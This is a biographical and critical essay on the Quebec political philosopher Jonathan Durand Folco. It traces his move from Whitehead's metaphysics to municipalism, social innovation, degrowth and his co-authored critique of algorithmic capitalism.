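# Jonathan Durand Folco: a professional biography

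## Who is Jonathan Durand Folco, and how was he trained?

Jonathan Durand Folco is a political philosopher from Quebec and an associate professor at Saint Paul University's Élisabeth Bruyère School of Social Innovation in Ottawa. He became known in 2017 with *À nous la ville!*, a book in favour of municipalism, the view that towns and cities, governed directly by their residents, are the best starting point for changing society. Readers who follow AI are more likely to know *Le capital algorithmique* (2023), which he wrote with Jonathan Martineau about capital that accumulates by extracting data and developing algorithms. His Saint Paul University staff page, *Jonathan Durand Folco*, also lists among his research interests the commons (resources that a community of users governs together), degrowth (a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries) and the rise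 of authoritarianism. He wrote about the last of these in *Fascisme tranquille* (2025).

### From metaphysics to the city

He did not begin as a political philosopher. His first diploma, in 2005, was in health sciences, from Collège Bois-de-Boulogne, one of the colleges that Quebec students attend between secondary school and university. He then took a BA in philosophy at the Université de Montréal (2009) and an MA at Université Laval in Quebec City (2011). According to the CV that his university posts, Université Saint-Paul's *Curriculum vitae*, the federal research council for the humanities gave him $17,500 for 2009–2010, and its Quebec counterpart $15,000 for the following year, to work on science and religion in the philosophy of Whitehead. (The CV has the federal money as a doctoral award. An older version, Université Saint-Paul's *Curriculum vitae* (2019), has it as a master's grant,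 which fits the dates better.)

Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947) was an English mathematician who turned to metaphysics late in life. He held that the basic units of reality are brief events, not the lasting things to which most people think events happen. A stone, in his view, is a long and very stable series of events. Each event takes account of the events before it, adds something of its own, and becomes material for later ones. He thought of this taking-account as a faint sort of experience, nearly always without consciousness. God also has a place in the system, mainly as the source of the possibilities open to each event, so it is hard to study Whitehead's science separately from his religion.

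Panpsychism is the more general view that mind, or something like it, is a basic feature of nature rather than something that appeared only with brains. Philosophers often count Whitehead as a kind of panpsychist. Durand Folco gave a talk on panpsychism and the "causal efficacy" of the normative at Laval in January 2010, and another under nearly the same title in Paris that July. The phrase refers to an old puzzle about whether norms can cause anything. When a driver stops at a red light because she ought to, does the obligation help cause her to stop, or do her neurons do all the causing? A panpsychist can reply that something like valuing was in physical processes from the start, so reasons need not act on them from outside. A well-known weakness of this reply is the combination problem. Nobody has a good account of how countless faint experiences add up to one mind that can have a reason.

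Laval's graduate faculty put him on its honour roll for his master's thesis, with a unanimous mention of excellence. The last talk on metaphysics in his CV, from May 2011, was about metaphysical egoism and altruism. The next talk listed, from February 2012, was about shale gas and democracy.

In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Transformer la ville par la démocratie participative et délibérative*, Durand Folco (2017) recalls attending a seminar on the political philosophy of the city in the autumn of 2011. He was then taking part in Occupons Québec, the local branch of the Occupy movement, which had taken over a public square in the Saint-Roch district. He calls this his inaugural experience and says it gave him enough to think about for the next five years. He credits Patrick Turmel, his thesis supervisor at Laval, with sparking his interest. His list of talks supports this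 account, though people often tidy up their past in acknowledgements.

### The thesis: neighbourhood councils that decide

He finished his doctorate in 2016, according to his staff page, or 2017, according to his CV and thesis. The federal council contributed $105,000 over three years. He spent the winter and spring of 2014 in Paris, where he met Marie-Hélène Bacqué, a sociologist of cities and participation whom he regards as the leading French authority on the subject.

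Philosophers had written a good deal about the city, participation and deliberation, but Durand Folco complains that they rarely brought the three together to propose a workable alternative to representative institutions. In a participatory democracy, citizens take part in decisions themselves instead of only electing the people who decide. In a deliberative democracy, a decision is legitimate because those concerned have reasoned about it together as equals. A system can have either feature without the other. For example, a referendum may involve no deliberation, and a good parliamentary committee deliberates without ordinary citizens taking part.

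He proposes neighbourhood councils that have both, along with the power to make decisions. In French he calls them *décisionnels* ("decision-making"), unlike advisory councils, whose views city hall can ignore. He calls such advisory arrangements "pseudo-participation" and raises five objections to them.

The moral case rests on a radical form of democratic equality and on the principle of affected interests, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This principle complicates his defence of neighbourhoods, since a decision about a road or a housing block also affects many people who live elsewhere. He therefore discusses the limits of local power in the second part of the thesis, on decentralisation, along with subsidiarity, the idea that a higher level of government should do only what a lower one cannot do well. He also argues for regional government, so his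 plan moves some power up as well as down.

In the order in which a city would have to settle them, the parts of the design are roughly these:

1. *Boundaries.* Someone has to say what a neighbourhood is. Durand Folco gives this a chapter, including what size works best and whether to redraw existing lines.
2. *Powers.* The city and the neighbourhood divide responsibilities along a continuum. He goes through transport, economic development, the environment and urban planning one at a time, and charts how Montreal divided its own powers between 2005 and 2016.
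3. *The assembly.* Residents meet face to face, in an assembly open to everyone.
4. *The decision.* They deliberate, in a broad sense of the word that is meant to let more kinds of people and speech in. Disagreement may survive this, so he also finds a place for negotiation and for the vote.
5. *The surroundings.* Digital tools and other participatory bodies support the assembly, which is one part of a larger "deliberative system".

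Before presenting his design for the assembly, Durand Folco considers whether neighbourhood business is too trivial to bother with and why anyone would attend. He then discusses the size of the group, the similarity of those who attend, the lack of time and the quality of discussion. Some of the discussion is empirical, citing figures on women's participation in town meetings (the New England assemblies where residents vote on local affairs) from 1970 to 1998, and on Porto Alegre, the Brazilian city whose residents helped to set the budget.

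He generally answers the practical difficulties with the last item on the list, using digital technology and complementary bodies to do what an evening meeting cannot. This is a fair answer to the problems of time and numbers. It is weaker on the problem of participants being too alike, because people who skip the meeting may well skip the website too. On that problem, the plan depends more on how the council treats those who do come. He also distinguishes modest digital reforms, such as tools for monitoring officials, from what he calls radical digital democracy, and he published an article on the latter in 2016.

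### A school of social innovation

By then he had taught one course at HEC Montréal, a business school, and one at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), both in 2015. Saint Paul University, a bilingual Catholic institution, had hired him in 2016 for a school that did not yet have students. The founding director was Philippe Dufort, a specialist in strategic studies, according to the school's staff list, Université Saint-Paul's *Professors* (2017). Durand Folco and Dufort set up the school with two other professors, the sociologist Anahi Morales Hudon and the political scientist Simon Tremblay-Pepin.

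The journalist Claude Lafleur interviewed two of the four in March 2017 for the Montreal daily *Le Devoir*, in a supplement that opens with *Innovation sociale*, an essay by Klein, Camus and colleagues (2017). The school was to open that autumn, and Lafleur called it a first in Canada and perhaps in North America. It was to teach critical social science alongside accounting, project management and human resources, and to give students a space to start their own projects. Tremblay-Pepin said that many organisations struggle to get past their third year, then their fifth, and that in democratic ones a single person often accumulates the power. He wanted students to be able to recognise that person early. Durand Folco promoted the school by saying that graduates would leave with a solid understanding of society, which management students normally do not get.

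According to his Université Saint-Paul CV, Durand Folco sat on the committees that created the certificate, graduate diploma, bachelor's degree, master's and doctorate in social innovation, and on the one that started the Atelier Mauril-Bélanger, the university's social innovation workshop. He has since supervised students in the doctoral programme. One of them studies public-commons partnerships, agreements in which a public authority supports a resource that citizens manage themselves. Another studies what activists learn from struggles over land in Quebec and France.

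He directed the school in 2019, when he was also president of the professors' association, and coordinated it in 2021–2022. In 2018 he helped found its research centre, the Centre de recherche sur les innovations et transformations sociales (CRITS), which he directed from 2020 to 2024. One of the centre's groups works on democratic economic planning. In 2024 Durand Folco published an article with Tremblay-Pepin and Ambre Fourrier on how people could decide together what they need before anyone plans to produce it.

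The date of his promotion to associate professor is less clear. His 2019 CV lists him as an assistant professor, as does a Université Saint-Paul staff list last modified in March 2022. His 2025 CV gives "associate professor" for the whole period since 2016, which must be his current title applied retroactively. If the staff list was up to date, he was promoted between 2022 and 2025.

### Three paths for social innovation

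Social innovation means new practices or organisations meant to meet social needs. People disagree about whether these should repair existing institutions or replace them, and even the founders differed. Tremblay-Pepin told Lafleur it was a very simple idea, in which communities of citizens solve a problem by their own means, without calling on the private sector or the state. Durand Folco defined it more broadly as actions by various actors to meet needs that neither the market nor the government meets, and he allowed that an innovation might come from a public institution or sometimes a private firm. He added that people also use it to seek new forms of organisation and ways of living. His example was Desjardins, the Quebec movement of financial cooperatives, which gave French Canadians a means of economic development in the early twentieth century, when they had no access to bank credit.

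Social innovation is a broad concept. In April 2017, at a conference of CRISES, a Quebec research centre on the subject, Durand Folco distinguished three paths that an innovation can take: commodification, recognition and emancipation. Roughly, it can become something to sell, win a place within existing institutions, or help people free themselves from the conditions that made it necessary. He published the argument as a book chapter in 2019.

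Other people's examples in the *Le Devoir* supplement illustrate the labels well. Organic food is an example of commodification. The sociologist Benoît Lévesque recalls that it began outside the market, until businesses found they could make money from it and changed some of their products. Lévesque sees this as good news because it shows small initiatives changing the dominant model. Someone who thinks in Durand Folco's terms would ask what the food movement lost in the process.

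Recognition fits Tremblay-Pepin's example, the history of Quebec daycare. In the 1970s, women who wanted to join the labour market set up neighbourhood daycares. These grew into an organised network and finally into the *centres de la petite enfance*, the province's subsidised childcare centres.

Emancipation is harder to illustrate, but the nearest case may be Parole d'excluEs, a Montreal organisation that helps people living in poverty form citizens' committees and run projects of their own choosing. One result is a food cooperative with 210 members, who each give three hours of work a month. But its researcher Isabel Heck concedes that the projects do not change the overall reality of a poor neighbourhood, and says the model would have to become institutional to have a greater effect. If she is right, emancipation requires recognition, so the paths are less separate than their labels make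 them seem.

Durand Folco's triad is close to one proposed by the philosopher Nancy Fraser. The economic historian Karl Polanyi had described a struggle between the spread of markets and society's efforts to protect itself from them, and Fraser added emancipation as a third force because protection can itself be oppressive. Durand Folco has recognition where Fraser has protection. He certainly knew Polanyi's work, since he wrote an article called "Polanyi contre Uber" for *Le Devoir* in 2016. Klein and colleagues, who are CRISES researchers, draw a simpler contrast in their essay between a minimal view, in which community groups make up for austerity and for what the market fails to provide, and a view that aims at real social transformation. They see getting new practices recognised as the way from the first to the second. For Durand Folco, recognition is one path among three, and an innovation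 could presumably gain recognition and go no further.

Durand Folco's preference for an emancipatory conception of social innovation became clearer over time. In 2021 he and Dan Furukawa Marques of Université Laval presented a paper on the social and political foundations of emancipatory social innovation. Its abstract, in CRISES's *Innovations sociales* (2021), begins from a conception they call "strong" and "emancipatory". That spring he also published an essay titled "Social innovation as a battlefield", and in 2022 he told participants at a summer school on entrepreneurship to think about social innovation beyond entrepreneurship.

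The teaching staff have also written two books together. *Manuel pour changer le monde* ("Handbook for changing the world", 2020) has seven authors, and *Social Innovation for Real-World Transformation* (2025) has the same seven and four more. Between them they hold doctorates in fields as far apart as management, philosophy and the arts, so the books combine the kinds of knowledge that the school set out to teach. The first book shares its title with a French podcast that Durand Folco made with colleagues in late 2018. Its five episodes covered how to work without a boss, take back vacant buildings, change the dynamics of exclusion, make things oneself and have an effect on one's city. In early 2021 he and Christopher Gunter, a colleague who works on cultural policy, made an English series, *Roadmaps for Changing the World*, whose name became the subtitle of the 2025 book. It covered larger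 and more openly political subjects, including how to reclaim democracy and the move from Black Lives Matter to calls to defund the police.

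## What did he argue about cities, democracy and ecology?

Durand Folco took up ecology at about the same time as the city. In 2012, while Quebecers were debating shale gas, he opposed it by drawing on the ideas of André Gorz (1923–2007), an Austrian-born French philosopher and one of the founders of political ecology. Political ecologists like Gorz go beyond environmental policy to criticise industrial society as a whole, and they offer their project as a rival to both liberalism and socialism.

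### An income that buys time

Durand Folco applied Gorz's ideas to the city in *L'écologie politique de la ville* (2013). He thought most work on the "sustainable city" amounted to managing the environment better while leaving growth alone. He wanted cities to make room for the autonomous sphere, which is all productive activity whose product is neither sold nor ordered by a public authority. His examples, taken from the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, include organising a street party, correcting a Wikipedia article and looking for an affordable care home for an elderly neighbour. Gross domestic product excludes all of this activity, which is part of his case against growth as a goal.

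A city can supply places for such activity, but residents also need time, and most of them have to spend much of theirs working for wages. His remedy was a guaranteed sufficient income, paid to everyone without conditions. Gorz had observed that firms needed less and less labour, and that more and more people alternated between short contracts and unemployment. A sufficient income would turn the periods without work into free time and let people refuse degrading work. The payment has to be enough to live on, because otherwise people must top it up with a poor job at whatever wage they can get, and the state ends up subsidising bad employers.

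The usual objection is that some people will live off the work of others. Durand Folco replies by asking what recipients should have to do in return. If they do publicly useful work, they undercut public employees who do the same work for proper pay. A government could require care work at home instead, but then officials would have to check how people look after their children and parents, and people forced to volunteer would work alongside those who chose to. He concludes that it is better to have no conditions. This is a good argument against conditions, but it doesn't really answer a worker who asks why she should pay for someone who does nothing.

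He refers readers to other authors on how to finance the income. At the end of the article, he asks whether the autonomous sphere needs a state, if only to pay for it, but leaves the question open.

### Socialism at city hall

Two years later, in *Le potentiel de l'écosocialisme municipal* (2015), he started from two "contradictions" of capitalism. The first, taken from Marx, is between capital and labour. The second, taken from the American Marxist James O'Connor, is between capital and the conditions that firms depend on but tend to wear out, such as water, soil, climate, schools, roads and public space. People encounter the first mostly at work and the second where they live. He concluded that the municipality, as the level of government closest to home, was a good place to fight the second.

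Durand Folco modelled his strategy on that of Paul Brousse (1844–1912), a French anarchist who became a reformist socialist. Brousse thought that people who demand everything at once generally get nothing, so he proposed dividing the ideal into stages and winning some of them now. He called this "possibilism". Durand Folco's contemporary example was Grenoble, where an alliance of greens, left-wing parties and citizens had won the 2014 election. Its platform included participatory budgets, lower pay for elected officials, free public transport for the young and the old, and organic local food in municipal canteens. Durand Folco did not think such reforms would be enough. Cities would experiment first, and he hoped a "democratic rupture" would follow once society was ready for it.

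### The argument of *À nous la ville!*

In his 2017 book, subtitled *Traité de municipalisme* ("Treatise on municipalism"), he turned these ideas into a programme. He also set out much of the argument in two articles, *Pour un municipalisme d'ici* (2016) and *Le municipalisme contre l'État* (2017).

In his simplified account, traditional socialists relied on labour, planning and the state. He proposes to rely on *milieux* (the places where people live, study and meet), commons and communes. As evidence for the importance of milieux, he cites conflicts that had recently brought people into the streets over tuition fees, shale gas and pipelines in Quebec, a plan to destroy Gezi Park in Istanbul, and a rise in bus fares in Porto Alegre. None of these conflicts began in a factory, but the list is selective, since it leaves out some large strikes. He grants that exploitation at work continues.

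His account of the commons relies on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied forests, pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that communities managed well without private owners or the state. He sees the same principle in free software and local currencies. But he argues that even a large number of separate commons will not replace capitalism. They need premises, tools and favourable by-laws, many of which a city council controls, so he thinks the commune is necessary too.

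He also traces a long history of the commune, part of which he reprinted as *Archéologie de la démocratie municipale* (2018). He points out that the *demos* in "democracy" first referred to the deme, the neighbourhood or village where Athenians ran local services and learned to govern. Rome could grant towns self-government as a legal status. In the Middle Ages, townspeople took it for themselves by swearing an oath to one another. He concludes that the centralised state was not inevitable, because confederations of towns remained a real alternative in Europe for centuries.

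Quebec's municipalities are far from this. The constitution puts them under provincial authority, and they have limited powers and little money. He also complains of endemic corruption and of a provincial government that was dismantling the bodies responsible for local and regional development. He therefore warns the left against simply winning city hall and running it well. Part of *À nous la ville!* is about these obstacles because, as he explained in a 2020 summary of the book, a movement that knows them can choose its strategy better.

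He wants to replace the present system with assemblies in which residents decide, like the neighbourhood councils in his thesis. Each municipality would write its own "communal constitution" instead of waiting for the constituent assembly that the left-wing party Québec solidaire wanted for the whole of Quebec. Elected officials would remain, but under a strict code of ethics, with term limits, recall, public diaries and a cap on pay. He set the cap at the median income in 2016 and at three times the minimum wage, a considerably higher figure, in 2017. The city would help commons grow, for example through community land trusts or a charter like Bologna's, under which citizens and the city jointly manage shared resources. The communes would then join in a "Commune of communes", since he thinks municipalism in a single city is absurd.

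To get there, he proposed a Réseau d'action municipale ("municipal action network"), which would link citizens' assemblies across Quebec and support independent candidates and new local parties in the 2017 elections. He had in mind the citizen platforms that took power in Barcelona and Madrid in 2015. Earlier efforts in Quebec had not lasted. The Front d'action politique, a Montreal alliance of citizens' committees, students and trade unionists, did not survive the October Crisis of 1970, when separatist kidnappings led the federal government to suspend civil liberties. A later network for municipal democracy lasted from 2006 to 2009.

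He also wanted the movement to talk less about left and right and more about the people against the oligarchy, which he thought would unite Montreal with the rest of Quebec. This strategy is risky because the nationalist right can benefit at least as much from resentment of distant elites, and a town with new powers can use them to keep out social housing.

### How far he follows Bookchin

Any French-speaking municipalist has to engage with the ideas of Murray Bookchin (1921–2006), the American founder of social ecology. In Bookchin's libertarian municipalism, residents govern themselves in face-to-face assemblies. For larger questions, the assemblies send delegates to a confederation, give them binding instructions and recall them if they disobey. Boisjean (2018) explains in *Le municipalisme libertaire* that the aim is to replace the state, after the failures of state communism, anarchist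 revolts and parliamentary reform.

Durand Folco set Bookchin aside in 2013 because Bookchin did not adopt the guaranteed income, but by 2017 he was relying on Bookchin's distinction between politics and the state. Bookchin defined politics as a community deliberating and deciding about its own affairs, and the state as a professional apparatus of coercion. Someone who accepts this distinction can oppose the state and still support government.

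But he stops short of Bookchin's conclusion. In a passage of the book that Cossart (2017) quotes in *Le communalisme comme « utopie réelle »*, he writes that municipalism need not be anarchist, though it is "resolutely anti-statist", meaning that it would transfer as many public powers as possible to local communities. The state could therefore lose most of its powers and still exist. The two are closer on elections. Bookchin accepted candidates for local office if they used it to hand power to the assemblies, but he rejected campaigns for higher office. Durand Folco also wants to embed representation in direct democracy, but he is more patient with partial reforms and the people who win them.

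His language in 2017 is more radical than his position. He takes up Marx's description of the state as a parasite, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to keep part of the state and have it pay everyone an income.

### A prize and a critic

Quebec's booksellers gave the book their essay prize, the Prix des libraires, in 2018. Cossart discussed it in the French journal *Participations*, together with *Utopies réelles* by the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright and three books on the Kurds. Wright's "real utopias" are existing institutions that anticipate a better society. Cossart thinks Durand Folco owes a good deal to Wright. Durand Folco uses Wright's three tests for an alternative (it should be desirable, viable and achievable) without naming him. He names Wright only to accuse him of "anti-revolutionary pessimism" for underrating movements that try to overturn the system.

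Her main criticisms concern his evidence. She finds that he jumbles together medieval communes, the Paris Commune and the Front d'action politique without a systematic historical inquiry, though he admits that his account is partial. She is also surprised that most of his present-day examples, such as citizens' juries in Berlin, give residents little power to decide, and that he gives only about fifteen lines to Rojava, the Kurdish region of Syria where a movement influenced by Bookchin had set up communes.

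The point about power is awkward for someone whose thesis dismissed advisory councils as pseudo-participation. More pages on Rojava might not have helped him much, however. Cossart reports the view of the political scientist Olivier Grojean that people there organised themselves only in less crucial matters, under a party that wanted to keep its monopoly. (She also doubts that Grojean had the fieldwork to be so sure, and cites researchers who visited and came away more hopeful.)

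Cossart remarks that the municipalist idea keeps coming back but never lasts. Durand Folco blames its defeats on stronger outside powers, which is plainly right for Paris in 1871. But if so, a federation of communes needs some way to withstand such powers, and a network of town assemblies doesn't obviously provide one.

### What happened when candidates ran

In early 2021 Durand Folco helped found the Vague écologiste au municipal ("municipal green wave"), a network that encouraged environmentalists to stand in that November's local elections. He said in Minim's *A green wave in Quebec municipal elections* that more than 150 candidates signed the network's declaration of principles and over 80 of them won, eight as mayors. CTV News' *Green wave sweeps across municipalities in Quebec after elections* reports 82 winners, most of them women, in at least 60 municipalities.

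Many local races in Quebec have only one candidate, so winning more than half the races is less impressive than it sounds. In 614 of the 1,104 municipalities, the mayor had no opponent. Carole Lebel, one of the network's winners, became a councillor in Sutton by acclamation. Co-coordinator Marie-Eve Bélanger-Southey made the more modest claim that the network pushed people to run who might not have otherwise, which was probably its real achievement.

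The declaration covered ecology, social justice and participatory democracy, but Bélanger-Southey said the candidates' own ideas were largely about protecting nature. Durand Folco agreed that this was not a municipalist movement "in the strict sense". He saw a new centre-left, green leadership, which social movements would have to "radicalize". He also describes the left-wing Jackie Smith as becoming mayor of Quebec City, but Bruno Marchand won that race. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Élections municipales 2025*, 4,607 of the 7,835 people who took local office in 2025 had no opponent, so there is still plenty of room for such a network.

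In *Élections municipales* (2021), Durand Folco and the geographer Ted Rutland debated the record of Projet Montréal, Mayor Valérie Plante's party, which had governed Montreal since 2017. Durand Folco credited the party with more buses, a network of cycle routes, a climate plan and a commissioner against racism. He still called it "social-liberal", because its economic strategy focused on competitiveness and attracting firms, and because it had refused to defund the police and done little about property speculation. He recommended critical support, arguing that a sympathetic mayor would be easier to pressure than her rival, Denis Coderre, as long as there was a movement to do it.

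Rutland replied that Projet Montréal had never been on the left. He argued that it served middle-class gentrifiers, who like bicycles and public squares, and protected them with a police budget that rose by $14.7 million in 2021. He said its housing by-law would produce some social housing, but gentrification would remove more cheap homes than that. He conceded that people might still have to vote for Plante to stop Coderre. The two men disagreed less about how to vote than about whether the party could be an ally afterwards. Plante won again, but in 2025 her successor as candidate took 35% of the vote and the party lost its council majority, according to the encyclopedia entry *Projet Montréal*.

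Barcelona came closer to what he had in mind. Barcelona en Comú, the platform he had held up as a model, ran the city from 2015 to 2023, and he later studied the public-commons partnerships there. One of the best known is Can Batlló, a former textile works that neighbours occupied in 2011 and now run under a long agreement with the council. Such agreements give residents secure use of property they could not afford to buy. But they also depend on a public authority honouring them after the next election, so they fit his more cautious arguments better than his attacks on the state.

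### Deciding what to produce

Durand Folco had long been sympathetic to degrowth, but in 2016 he complained that its supporters, like the ecosocialists, had no comprehensive and practical institutions to offer. He proposed municipalism as the political answer. This left an economic problem, because a society cannot decide how much to produce overall through separate commons, and he had dropped planning from his list of principles.

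He returned to planning in a 2024 article on collective needs, written with Fourrier and Tremblay-Pepin. The subject matters especially for degrowth, because a society that intends to produce less has to choose what to keep. In a market, the choice depends on what people will pay for, so a rich household may keep its third car while a poor district loses its bus. Under central planning, officials decide, whereas under democratic planning the people concerned would debate the choice first.

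He had sketched a similar plan in 2013, proposing an inventory of collective needs, such as water, energy, food, transport and everyday clothing, that local systems would then meet. Any such plan has to deal with people who overstate their needs and with goods, such as medicines, that no town can make for itself. It would also take up much of residents' time, which is another reason to want the free time his guaranteed income was supposed to provide.

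In 2023 he published *Réinventer la démocratie*, subtitled "from participation to collective intelligence". Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could alone. In his thesis, he had defended participation mainly on the moral ground that people should have a say in what affects them. Those who believe in collective intelligence can also argue that people will often decide well.

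The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance is below half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Neighbours who resemble one another also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent. Who attends the meeting therefore affects the quality of the decisions as well as their fairness.

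## How did he come to write about AI with Jonathan Martineau?

Durand Folco first took an interest in digital technology as a tool for the kind of democracy he was designing in his thesis. *Vers une démocratie numérique radicale* (Durand Folco, 2016) describes six ways the internet can affect politics, drawn from the researchers Fung, Gilman and Shkabatur. It can bring more voices into public debate, let people produce things together without a boss, as on Wikipedia, or let them vote on decisions directly. It can also help whistleblowers expose secrets, parties and associations mobilise their members, and citizens report problems to the authorities. In his view, Fung and his co-authors favoured whistleblowing, mobilising and reporting, which suit the political system as it is, and underrated the uses that might change it.

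He conceded several points to the sceptics. An app called SeeClickFix lets people report potholes, but without a city government to fix them it would only be "See-Click". Online debate tends to gather like-minded people, and a small share of users produce most of what everyone reads. He also agreed that politicians had little reason to share power, so digital democracy would need a political innovation before a technical one. But he dismissed concerns about fraud too quickly. He pointed out that people bank online without trouble and that Estonia introduced electronic voting in 2005. However, a bank can trace and reverse a bad payment because it knows who made it, and a secret ballot is meant to prevent such tracing.

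The titles in his Université Saint-Paul CV suggest that over the next few years he turned from what citizens could do with the technology to the firms that own it. He had already drawn on Polanyi to criticize Uber in February 2016. In 2018 he wrote a preface about taking back digital tools for Philippe de Grosbois's book on the battles over the internet. In 2019 he published an article on whom the "smart city" serves (a city that uses sensors and data to run its services), and another on whether algorithms could speed up the ecological transition. In 2020 he co-wrote a piece on the need for digital sobriety. That September he published his reflections on American imperialism and "algorithmic capitalism" in *L'Esprit libre*, so he was using the phrase before his first listed work with Martineau.

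### Working with Martineau

Jonathan Martineau, a historian of ideas who teaches at the Liberal Arts College of Concordia University in Montreal, had written *Time, Capitalism and Alienation*, on the making of modern time. In March 2021, he and Durand Folco gave a talk on digital data and surveillance capitalism at a Quebec college. That year they published their first joint article, a map of resistance to algorithmic capitalism, in the journal *Possibles*.

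Durand Folco and Martineau probably shared an interest in time. In 2020 Durand Folco interviewed the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who is known for his theory that modern life keeps accelerating. In 2023 he and Martineau published one article on the paradox of acceleration and another on labour. Martineau is the first author of both, and of *Vers une théorie globale du capitalisme algorithmique* (2024). Alphabetical order would have put Durand Folco first, so Martineau may well have led that work. Durand Folco is listed first on the book, but that may only reflect alphabetical order. His clearest contribution to it is the virtue ethics, on which he had published an article with Pascale Devette in 2020 and one of his own in 2022.

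Durand Folco's view of labour had changed somewhat. His 2013 case for a guaranteed income relied on Gorz's observation that firms needed less and less labour. Ten years later, he and Martineau called the end of work a myth. In their view, automation threatens many jobs but keeps creating new, often insecure and badly paid tasks for people. That could still justify a guaranteed income, but mainly as a way for people to refuse bad work, and less as a way to share the free time that machines create.

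### Why a theory of algorithms needs a theory of capitalism

*Le capital algorithmique* came out in 2023 with Écosociété, which also published *À nous la ville!*. Each of the book's twenty chapters defends one thesis. In the English edition, *Algorithmic Capital*, Durand Folco and Martineau hold that "a theory of algorithms needs a theory of capitalism". For example, an engineer can explain how a recommendation system ranks videos. But to explain why the firm wants a ranking that keeps people watching, you have to know that it sells their attention to advertisers and that its rivals do the same. An ethicist might ask whether the ranking is fair, whereas Durand Folco and Martineau would start with who owns the system and what the owner needs from it.

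Durand Folco and Martineau take their idea of capitalism from Nancy Fraser, who calls it an "institutionalized social order". She means that markets depend on things outside them, such as laws, nature and the unpaid work of raising children. Their study of algorithms in *Le capital algorithmique* therefore extends well beyond business to homes, courts, police forces and mines. This approach also gave Durand Folco an answer to his 2019 question about ecology. He and Martineau argue that algorithms will speed up the ecological crisis because they require a vast material infrastructure and a great deal of energy.

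In *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, an interview with Berthier (2024), Durand Folco explained that firms both earn money from data, for example by letting advertisers target people, and use it to train AI. On YouTube, viewers watch for free, advertisers pay to reach them, and some popular creators get a share. YouTube also learns more from every view about what will keep the next viewer watching. A better system attracts more people, who supply more data, so firms compete above all over their algorithms. This is why he and Martineau prefer "algorithmic capitalism" to "data capitalism" or "platform capitalism".

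The same knowledge gives firms power over people. In the interview, Martineau gives the example of car insurers, which are testing sensors so they can lower the premium of a driver who respects the speed limit. Insurers could also raise it the moment she runs a red light, or stop the car from starting if she hasn't paid. Nobody has to threaten her or change her opinions. Durand Folco and Martineau call this way of steering behaviour, through data and control over what people see, "algorithmic governmentality", a term they take from critical scholars such as Antoinette Rouvroy. Governments use it too. When police predict crime from past arrests, they send more officers to the places they already watched most, make more arrests there, and so seem to confirm the prediction.

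Durand Folco and Martineau date the new stage of capitalism to the years after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when neoliberal capitalism was faltering, machine learning was improving, and a business model pioneered by Google was spreading to industries as different as farming and finance. As evidence, Martineau told Berthier that investment changed direction after the crisis and that technology firms overtook banks and extractive companies in profitability and stock-market value. These changes alone don't show that capitalism now works by different rules.

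Much of their account of data comes from Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that firms collect data on people's behaviour, turn the data into predictions and sell these to advertisers. Durand Folco and Martineau accept most of this but complain that she leaves out labour, because the capitalists she describes take things from users but don't seem to exploit any workers. To add labour to the account, they draw on Kate Crawford, who has studied the mines and low-paid work behind AI.

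They disagree more sharply with the "technofeudal" view. According to La Vie des idées (2021), the economist Cédric Durand holds that platforms predict and steer people's choices so well that consumers and producers depend on them much as people once depended on feudal lords. Durand Folco and Martineau agree that platforms collect rent. Uber, for instance, takes a commission on each ride because it owns the algorithm that matches drivers with passengers. But a platform also organises the work of many people and has to keep developing its algorithms to stay ahead of its rivals, whereas a lord could live on rent for generations without improving his land. Durand Folco and Martineau therefore see platforms as ordinary capitalist firms and feudalism as at best a metaphor.

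### Who makes Alexa

The theory is easiest to grasp in the 2023 article on labour, which divides the work behind AI into four "moments": extractive, industrial, digital and domestic. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, involves all four.

A smart speaker, like nearly all electronic devices, contains tantalum, which comes from an ore called coltan. According to the article, more than 80% of the world's coltan lies in an area that straddles Rwanda and the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Some miners there work at gunpoint for armed groups, and others dig for themselves in dangerous pits. Many miners cannot tell coltan from cassiterite, a similar-looking ore that sells at a very different price, and the middlemen profit from this.

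Industrial workers then assemble the device in factories. The authors describe Foxconn's Shenzhen complex, which makes iPhones and products for many other companies. It employed more than 430,000 people, who often worked twelve hours a day and were housed in company dormitories. After a wave of suicides in 2010, the company barred the windows and put up nets.

The assistant depends on digital labor, from the well-paid engineers who design it to the much larger number of people who prepare and check the data. These people might transcribe recordings or judge whether a voice assistant's reply fits the question. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for such piecework, the median worker earned less than $2 an hour, according to figures from the sociologist Antonio Casilli. Durand Folco and Martineau also count users as workers, because their requests give Amazon data to improve the system.

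Alexa takes over some domestic work, such as ordering supplies, preferably from Amazon, and collects data on how the household lives. It also takes over some emotional work, since people often shout at it and it answers politely. The researchers Schiller and McMahon suggest that this may spare an overworked and underpaid domestic worker from the family's bad temper. Durand Folco and Martineau worry that shouting at Alexa also teaches the family to shout at whoever does the housework.

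The user hears only a helpful voice. The authors compare this with Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which people mistake the results of human labour for natural properties of the product. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, acknowledged the human labour more openly than most when he called Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence".

The article also predicts that the spread of algorithms will require more and more people to train and supervise them. This now looks doubtful, since developers use AI models to label and write much of the data on which they train other models. The argument about mines and factories holds up better, because more AI requires more hardware. It is less clear that all these people form one "global worker", an idea the authors borrow from Marx. A Congolese miner and someone in Toronto asking Alexa about the weather are both useful to Amazon, but they have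 little else in common and no obvious reason to organise together.

### Ouellet's critique

The most detailed criticism came from the left. Maxime Ouellet, who teaches at UQAM's media school, spends seventeen pages on the book in *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* (2024). The title echoes *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx's attack on the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Ouellet has his own theory of "cybernetic capitalism", which Écosociété published in 2016. He calls the book's survey of the literature monumental and counts 870 notes, but he thinks Durand Folco and Martineau failed to produce the general theory they promised.

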